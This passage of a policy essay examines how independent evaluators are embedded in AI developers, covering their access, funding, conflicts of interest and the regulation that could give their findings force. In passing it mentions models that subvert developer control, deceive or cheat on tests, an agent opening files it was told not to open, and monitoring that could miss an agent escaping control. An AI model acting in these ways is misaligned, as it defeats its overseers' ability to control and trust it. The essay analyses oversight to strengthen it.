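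Without waiting for lawmakers, a developer could fill part of this gap by promising in writing not to punish staff for good-faith conversations with an embedded evaluator, and by listing the subjects the promise doesn't cover. Anthropic's encouragement to share comes close to this but isn't a promise that an employee could enforce.

### OpenAI's rules for contact with staff

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 answered some of the questions in the letter, though perhaps not as the three had hoped. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's team may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not authorised approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

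The rule is clear, which should reassure authorised staff, but it excludes many of the people an evaluator would most like to hear from. An engineer who thinks her manager is ignoring a problem would have to let the company know that she wants to discuss it with outsiders. OpenAI can still use the list to make sure evaluators reach people who know the subject and to prevent accidental leaks. A rule that let any employee request a private conversation through someone outside her chain of command would serve those purposes nearly as well.

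The four arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each team member |
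| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring system again | METR sets its own priorities, but within that run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings |

The evaluators still have less access than an employee. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and gave each one different terms.

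OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It now presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge, and took the omission as a sign that it was retreating from the pledge. However, a pilot that starts small and expands would look the same at this stage. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which will be an early test of whether OpenAI is retreating or expanding gradually.

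Some of the terms give evaluators a good chance of influencing decisions. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is especially important for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce cannot publish results about them. A warning about such a model could still reach the board members who oversee the company's safety decisions, and OpenAI's managers could not cut it first.

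Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these rights as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo may need to use those rights because OpenAI can withhold information from it on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though not merely because the information is unfavourable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would give OpenAI little reason to change anything, unless it also made clear that it was inconclusive because of the missing access.

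### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is useful because researchers have had decades to study whether being close to a company makes supervisors more effective or more lenient.

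Some of the evidence favours working closely with a company. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after an American regulator closed some field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser looked at banks that received extra attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district. These banks held safer loans than comparable banks elsewhere, without growing more slowly or earning less.

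Closeness can also make supervisors deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with staff, said that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that people inside the New York Fed were reluctant to speak up. Supervisors depended on the banks for information and did not want to spoil the relationship.

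These findings are compatible. Supervisors who are close to a bank learn more about it but may then act less on what they learn. The studies of risk suggest banks behaved more cautiously on balance when supervisors paid them more attention.

That result may not carry over to AI, because bank examiners have a regulator's powers behind them. They can demand the bank's records, and the regulator can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Bankers know this even when an examiner raises doubts informally. METR's staff can only try to persuade Anthropic, or publish their findings. Anthropic could also decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot refuse to be examined. Evaluators therefore have at least as much reason as examiners to be deferential.

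Federal law also protects bank employees from retaliation if they tell a banking regulator about a possible violation of the law. An Anthropic employee who takes a worry to METR has no clear equivalent protection.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over examiners, who must keep nearly all their findings confidential. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, so other researchers could at least criticize a deferential report. OpenAI's protocol also includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which could make evaluators less tempted to please a possible future employer.

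### Can six people cover a large developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with banks makes Anthropic look worse. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and test results, and to leave some things unreviewed as a result.

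He is right about the volume. When Anthropic looked for further security incidents in the summer, it searched about 481 million transcripts. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need more than 2,000 years to read them all. AI models can do most of the reading, but the one METR and Redwood used for this in the Hugging Face investigation made errors.

A small team can still answer some questions well, such as how much of the agents' activity is monitored, by checking only a few hundred randomly chosen sessions. Sampling is much worse at finding rare events, such as a single attempt at sabotage among thousands of transcripts.

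To find rare events, evaluators depend on someone who already suspects where to look. An engineer who remembers that a training run behaved oddly in June could save them months of searching, if she feels safe mentioning it. If staff keep quiet, adding a few more evaluators would do little to make up for it.

Krell's test is whether Anthropic embeds more evaluators as its models become more capable. That may be difficult even if the company wants to do it. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC, so the six at Anthropic were already more than a tenth of the organisation.

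## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Placing more evaluators inside more companies would be expensive, and someone would have to choose them. Developers currently decide which evaluators to invite, and sometimes pay them too. Either practice can weaken an evaluator's influence.

Payment can affect how an evaluator words its findings. Suppose an evaluator drafts "the monitoring system is inadequate" shortly before the company decides whether to renew the evaluator's contract. If the evidence also supports "the monitoring system has room for improvement", the evaluator may choose that milder wording and sincerely believe it is being fair. The company's managers then read a statement that is true of every monitoring system, and give the repair no priority.

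A developer's choice of evaluator can distort the findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of serious sabotage by a model at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, an average of 4%. If the developer knows from earlier reports which evaluators tend to give low estimates and invites only the two lowest, the public hears an average of 1.5%. Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts were worried about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

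The evidence from AI so far is mixed. METR has acknowledged that its wish for developers to keep inviting outsiders affected how it edited the Hugging Face report, and it left some unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report*. But it also criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, evidently without losing access, since Anthropic gave it much more data in August and desks in the company's offices by October. A less prominent evaluator may have more to fear, because a developer could stop inviting it without anyone noticing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

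### METR's donations and free access

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reported. It is funded mainly by foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

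These donations have grown quickly. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. The two aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay out their commitments over several years. Still, Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance costs $1 million, so $71 million would cover about 70 of them.

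For now, METR seems to lack researchers more than money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough of them despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Developers compete for the same researchers and can offer them company shares.

METR still depends on developers for access, including free use of their models. The model use for its analysis of the Hugging Face attack was worth less than 1% of the $71 million, so METR could probably afford to pay for public models if a developer withdrew its free credits. Losing access to unreleased models, raw chains of thought and interviews with engineers would do far more damage, because METR cannot buy these from anyone else.

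Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence because of its personal and financial ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR's summary of this rule doesn't mention outside investors in those companies, so it addresses only part of the criticism.

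METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the same standards.

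Applying that standard strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. An evaluator can deal with some of these conflicts by keeping people off particular projects, but that is difficult in a field so small that most of its members know each other. Disclosing the remaining conflicts helps readers allow for them, though readers still won't know how much allowance to make.

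Donors can also bias an evaluator. Someone who gives money because they fear losing control of AI may be more impressed by an alarming result than a reassuring one. This would push METR's findings in the opposite direction from its need for access, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. METR judged the catastrophic risk described in Anthropic's August report to be low, which suggests that it is willing to disappoint such donors.

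### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system. It believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, it plans to use different arrangements with different evaluators, and it said it was paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent.

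Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. This doesn't mean that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion, but Accenture presumably wants a return on its investment, and the obvious customers are AI developers. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. Having several customers would make it less dependent on Anthropic, though all of them would have an interest in lenient reports. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that, without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

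Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group, for which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture*, 2025). In Anthropic's announcement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the partnership would help clients move from experimenting with AI to using it throughout their businesses.

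This business is probably a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee, which a company as large as Accenture could easily do without. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude agents often ignore their users' instructions, publishing that would make it harder for thousands of the company's consultants to recommend Claude to clients, and the evaluators' senior managers would know it.

Accenture also has some reasons to be frank. If it vouched for a model that then damaged a client's systems, it could lose the client. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations, which is plausible. These reasons are strongest for faults that customers would notice. Accenture has much less reason to investigate whether Anthropic is automating its own research too quickly, because Accenture's clients may benefit from better models for years before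 any harm appears.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the standard Anthropic set a month later, in October. Anthropic wrote, as Clubic also reported, that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to take Anthropic's money without depending on it. METR takes no money, but its six embedded staff depend on Anthropic operationally because they work with its offices, computers and internal systems.

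| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | What it could lose by displeasing a developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, and a small contract with the European AI Office | Access to unreleased models, documents and staff; free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, and Accenture's own investment | The fee, access and part of its business selling services based on Claude |
| AI Security Institute | The British government | Early access to models |

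### The open letter

The public letter that researchers signed in September also set out how evaluators should be owned and paid. More than 100 people had signed it by the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. According to The Straits Times, they wanted embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- AI developers do not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them.
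- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Tom's Guide pointed out that the joint business group appears to conflict with the condition on other business. Whether it formally conflicts depends on what counts as "significant", but a group meant to include 30,000 people would be hard to call minor.

The signatories would allow a fee such as Anthropic's, provided it did not depend on the evaluator's findings. That is a reasonable compromise, since a ban on all payment would leave evaluation to governments and organisations with generous donors. But a developer can meet this condition and still decline to renew the contract after a critical report. A long contract that the developer cannot end early would protect the evaluator better, at least until its last year.

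The letter's financial conditions also leave the developer free to choose its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues address this more directly by recommending standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

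Anthropic has taken a small step towards giving up the choice of evaluator. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is weaker than letting an outsider choose, because the trust is part of the company's own governance, but its members may be less inclined than managers to prefer a lenient reviewer.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. If every developer invites METR because it is the best-known evaluator, a mistake in METR's methods could affect what the public believes about the whole industry, even though no developer chose METR for leniency.

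### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to who pays and chooses them comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The auditor's report went to the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

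The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not choose.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of doing the measurements properly.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. These are known as back-checks.
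- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed more closely with the back-checks.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. About 73% of them were between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% of the independent readings.

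Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many of them audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the reformed group, where their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant and somebody might check their work. The change therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

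The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as ordering a plant to close or having its water and electricity cut off, for extreme violations.

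### What would carry over to AI

The result for auditors who worked in both groups is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that the same person may report differently under different terms, so an evaluator's good character is not enough protection. Anthropic's proposal for pooled funding would copy one part of the experiment, but if developers continued to choose their own evaluators, an evaluator would still have a reason to please them.

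Duflo and her colleagues changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked all at once, so their main result does not show how much central payment would achieve by itself. A pooled fund to pay AI evaluators might do much less than the full set of changes did in Gujarat.

Back-checks would be fairly easy to adopt for some evaluations. If an evaluator reports that a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, a second team could draw its own random sample of sessions and count how many were monitored. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for research into the quality of audits and publish the results. Even a small chance of a check could make evaluators more careful, if developers agree to give the second team access.

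Back-checks would be less useful for the more difficult judgements. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on similar days should get similar figures, so a large difference suggests an error or a lie. But if a back-check of METR's work on the speedup at Anthropic produced Toby Ord's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, that would not show that METR had been careless or biased, because honest experts disagree about the method. Paying evaluators by how closely they agree with a back-check could even discourage them from reporting an unusual but correct conclusion.

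Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do much the same job. Freedman's estimate of a few dozen evaluators worldwide includes organisations that specialise in biology, cybersecurity or the inner workings of models. Randomly assigning a biology group to study an AI agent's message board would waste everyone's time. A more practical version would let an outside body choose from two or three qualified groups. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as the group's work for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

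The starting point also differs. Gujarat's auditors had been misreporting on a large scale, so reform could achieve a lot. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify their results, and several have published findings that developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet, so reform may improve honesty much less. But nobody has done back-checks on AI evaluators, and it took back-checks to measure the misreporting in Gujarat.

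The effect on emissions is the hardest result to apply to AI. The plants had to submit to an audit, and the report went to a regulator that could punish them. An AI developer can decline most evaluations, and when it accepts one, the report usually goes to the developer. Better terms for evaluators could make their reports more honest, but developers could still ignore them. The experiment is good evidence that how auditors are paid and chosen affects what they report, but weak evidence that improving those terms would change what an AI developer does.

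### The charge that evaluators lend legitimacy

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think that evaluators without power do more harm than good. They point out that a test makes nobody safer unless somebody acts on the result. In its published account of how evaluations could reduce risk, Apollo Research assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action on worrying results. The campaigners reply that no such regulation exists, and that no developer has had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation.

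The campaigners also argue that evaluators have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but disagree widely about how likely that is. The campaigners therefore think a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. Now, it can continue unless somebody else demonstrates a danger, and charities and taxpayers often pay for the work of looking for one.

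The campaigners also argue that working with well-known evaluators makes a developer look supervised, which could make the public and politicians less inclined to demand real supervision. They believe that evaluators have drawn money and talented people away from the effort to pass laws, too. SE Gyges makes a similar complaint about comparing METR to bank examiners. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that presenting it as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

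The campaigners are largely right about releases. No developer appears to have said publicly that an outside evaluator led it to delay or cancel a model. But they go too far in concluding that evaluations have little value without regulation. CAISI had no power over OpenAI, yet its report led the company to repair ChatGPT Agent quickly. The campaigners' argument is stronger for dangers that would be hard to remove, such as a tendency to deceive or research that is moving too fast.

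The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a good example of borrowed legitimacy, because a hurried reader could mistake its mention of external testing for a confirmation that METR never gave. METR often warns readers about the limits of its work, but someone who reads only the developer's summary won't see a warning in METR's report.

### How defenders of evaluation reply

Defenders argue that a legislature can't easily require tests that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators first develop the methods and train the staff, a law can then require work they already do. A government could instead set up a powerful agency and let it work out the technical details, but that would need more political support, and the agency might become slow without making anyone safer.

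American drug regulation offers some support to both sides. Since 1938, manufacturers have had to give the government evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required them to prove that new drugs work. The existing agency and its expertise made the stricter law easier to carry out, as the defenders would expect. But both laws followed disasters, so good tests alone may not persuade politicians to act.

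The charge about the burden of proof fits some evaluations much better than others. If an evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities and finds none, the company gets the benefit of the doubt. But when METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it didn't have to prove that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had to show that the risk was low. The campaigners want companies to bear that burden, but Anthropic could fail to meet it and continue anyway.

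Defenders respond to criticism of personal ties by saying that expertise is rare and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise. They would prefer critics to point to specific decisions that evaluators got wrong. That is fairer to individuals, but outsiders rarely see those decisions, and a finding that an evaluator quietly dropped leaves no public trace. Outsiders can easily document a shared office or a former job, so these ties are sometimes the only available evidence of bias, though they are weak evidence.

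Defenders can also argue that if evaluators stopped, developers would probably continue to test their own models, and the public would know less about the results. Without METR and Redwood Research, for example, readers of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack could not have known how rarely the agents refused to take part. The campaigners would answer that the same people could have spent their time warning the public directly. Nobody knows how much that would have achieved.

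### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could test the claim that evaluators make people complacent by randomly assigning people to read one of three descriptions of the same AI model. The first would say that the developer had tested the model, the second that an outside evaluator had also tested it, and the third would add that the evaluator had no power to stop the release. If only the second group supported regulation less than the first group did, evaluators could do much of what the campaigners ask by stating their lack of power more prominently. If the second and third groups both supported it less, and by the same amount, the campaigners' objection would be much stronger.

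In September 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. His remarks fit the campaigners' fear that voluntary evaluation will substitute for law, although he may have opposed regulation anyway. But CNBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported two California bills on independent verification, and that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. This counts against the idea that developers use evaluators only to keep regulation away, though companies may find it easier to support a law based on arrangements they helped design.

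The claim about money and talent is harder to test, because donations to evaluators and political interest in AI both rose sharply in 2026. Interviews could help show what METR's new donors would otherwise have funded. The campaigners' claim would be stronger if many of them would have paid for campaigns to pass laws. If most would have given to medical research or nothing at all, evaluators have taken little money from those campaigns.

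A record of who asked for access and who received it would help to settle whether developers penalise evaluators for criticism. With enough cases, outsiders could see whether developers turned away evaluators who had written harsh reports more often than those who had written mild ones. Transluce has promised to publish what it requests from OpenAI and what the company declines, which would be a start. The record would also have to include organisations that no developer invited, and at present only those organisations can report that they were left out.

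## When regulators, customers or investors can act on a finding

A developer risks much less by ignoring an evaluator's advice than by ignoring a regulator's order or the loss of a large customer. An evaluator without power can therefore gain influence if its findings reach someone who can penalize the developer for not acting. Regulators, customers, insurers and investors can all do this, but they respond to different kinds of findings.

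### One finding, four routes

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests an AI agent that a developer sells to banks. In one task out of every 500, the agent opens files it was instructed not to open. The developer advertises that the agent always respects the limits customers set. Fixing the fault would delay the next version by two months and cost $30 million in sales.

A regulator can demand the developer's test records and internal messages, which the evaluator may never have seen. If the fault breaks a rule and the fine is $1 million a day, 60 days of inaction would cost the developer $60 million, twice as much as the repair. But the regulator can do little if no rule covers the fault. California's law on advanced AI, for example, deals with catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that term, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people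 or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that opens the wrong files at a bank would probably not meet that definition.

A customer can act on a finding without showing that anyone broke a rule. A bank that plans to give the agent 5,000 tasks a day can expect it to open forbidden files about ten times a day. The bank can postpone the purchase or make the repair a condition of the contract. It has less leverage if every competing agent has the same fault, and none if it never hears of the finding. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

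The bank's insurer can put a price on the fault. Ten violations a day make 3,650 a year. If one in 1,000 leads to a $200,000 claim, the insurer can expect to pay about $730,000 a year, so it will raise the premium by at least that much or refuse to cover the agent. The bank can then show the developer what the fault costs. This works badly for catastrophes that have never happened, because the insurer has no past claims to help it estimate how often they will occur and might be unable to pay for one.

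Investors can sue if a developer misled them. In an American fraud case, they generally have to show, among other things, that a statement was misleading on an important point and that the developer knew this or was reckless. If an evaluator told the developer on March 1 about a fault that contradicted one of its claims, and the developer repeated the claim to investors on April 1, the evaluator's report helps to prove that the developer knew. Even a private report can make it riskier for a developer to make a false statement. People who buy newly issued shares have an easier case if the false statement is in the offering document, because they don't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive them.

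The developer can avoid such a lawsuit by disclosing the fault, even if it doesn't fix it. Similarly, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its threshold for research speed, but it didn't promise to slow down. Investors may even prefer that the developer leave the fault unfixed if fixing it would reduce profits.

### What happened at Volkswagen

The best-known case of a regulator acting on outsiders' tests comes from the car industry. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars, done for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although their models had passed the official laboratory tests.

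The researchers had no power over Volkswagen, but California and federal regulators did. The regulators questioned the company for more than a year, and Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. They then made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained why its cars emitted more on the road than in official tests. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the tests and reduced emissions only while they were running.

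The researchers' influence is unusually easy to trace because the company resisted the evidence while it could still sell cars and confessed when it was about to lose that ability. The regulators could also repeat the tests and compare the results with a numerical limit. An AI regulator would often be unable to do either, since nobody has agreed on a limit for how often a model may deceive people.

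Official reactions in AI have tended to follow developers' own disclosures, so they are harder to credit to evaluators. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). METR and Redwood Research published their investigation five weeks later. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that order as seemingly a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks, which developers had publicised themselves.

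### Rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, but NPR notes that using outside evaluators is only a recommendation. But companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators without success. They also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, though the code sets no deadline for answering each of an evaluator's recommendations.

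The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million.

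An outside evaluator cannot trigger these powers itself, but the Act provides for a scientific panel that can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. An evaluator with strong evidence could try to persuade the panel to send an alert, though the evaluator's contract with the developer might prevent this if the evidence is confidential.

American states have concentrated on transparency. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a third such law, SB 315, in 2026. All three require developers to publish a safety policy and disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. A writer from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework".

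The objection fits California's law best. Developers there must say to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they may use none, and they don't have to reply to those they do use. The Illinois law adds annual outside audits, but only from 2028. Until then, developers in Illinois are about as free to ignore unwelcome advice as those in California.

Under these laws, a voluntary evaluation can still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. If a developer says it tests whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and an evaluator shows that it skipped one, the state may have a case. The developer can also be liable for breaking its published policy. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but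 also a reason to make them vague.

California lawmakers have considered two other ways to make outside evaluation matter. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems. A developer whose certified system hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to evaluation, but it would also have given them a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and where people could report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

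### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require two kinds of outside assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on the developers that spend the most. The table combines the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, with the thresholds in the same office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

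| | Annual compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo it | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| What the outsider asks | Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Are the policy and the safeguards good enough? |
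| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the result | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to federal and participating state officials and publishes it within 30 days | A federal official and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted version within 30 days |
| Must the developer reply? | The bill requires no written reply | Yes, within 14 days |

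The official in the table is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. In a hypothetical example, a verifier reports on May 1 that a company's monitoring would probably miss an agent escaping the company's control, and recommends fixing the monitoring before the next training run. The company has until May 15 to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. By May 31, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion of its response.

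The Under Secretary would have such a report on the first day, so a manager couldn't leave it unread for a year. The Under Secretary could later order another assessment to check whether the company had made the repair. The developer would also have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any report would have to describe serious limits on that access, and the public version would have to explain the redactions, so nobody could hide them as OpenAI was able to in the review of its monitoring system.

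But the section on verification doesn't clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations. Its penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as not replying or misrepresenting what the company has done. A company could reply on time that it will improve the monitoring next year, receive the verifier's opinion that this is inadequate, and start the training run anyway.

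A breach of the company's own policy is different, because the bill legally requires the company to follow that policy. If a company promises in its policy to monitor all training runs, an auditor who finds an unmonitored run has found a violation. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these policies, so companies would find it harder to avoid violations by promising very little.

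The government could stop a model only in an emergency. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day per violation.

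Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom has promoted independent verification for years and wants it to succeed, but its criticism is sound, because most of what METR and Apollo Research have reported, such as weak monitoring or a model that conceals its mistakes, falls well short of an imminent catastrophe.

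The bill deals with only some of the conflicts of interest in today's evaluations. It would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making the fee depend on the result. Whether this would rule out Accenture, which sells services based on Anthropic's models, depends on what counts as a financial interest. The developer would still choose its own auditor and its own licensed verifier.

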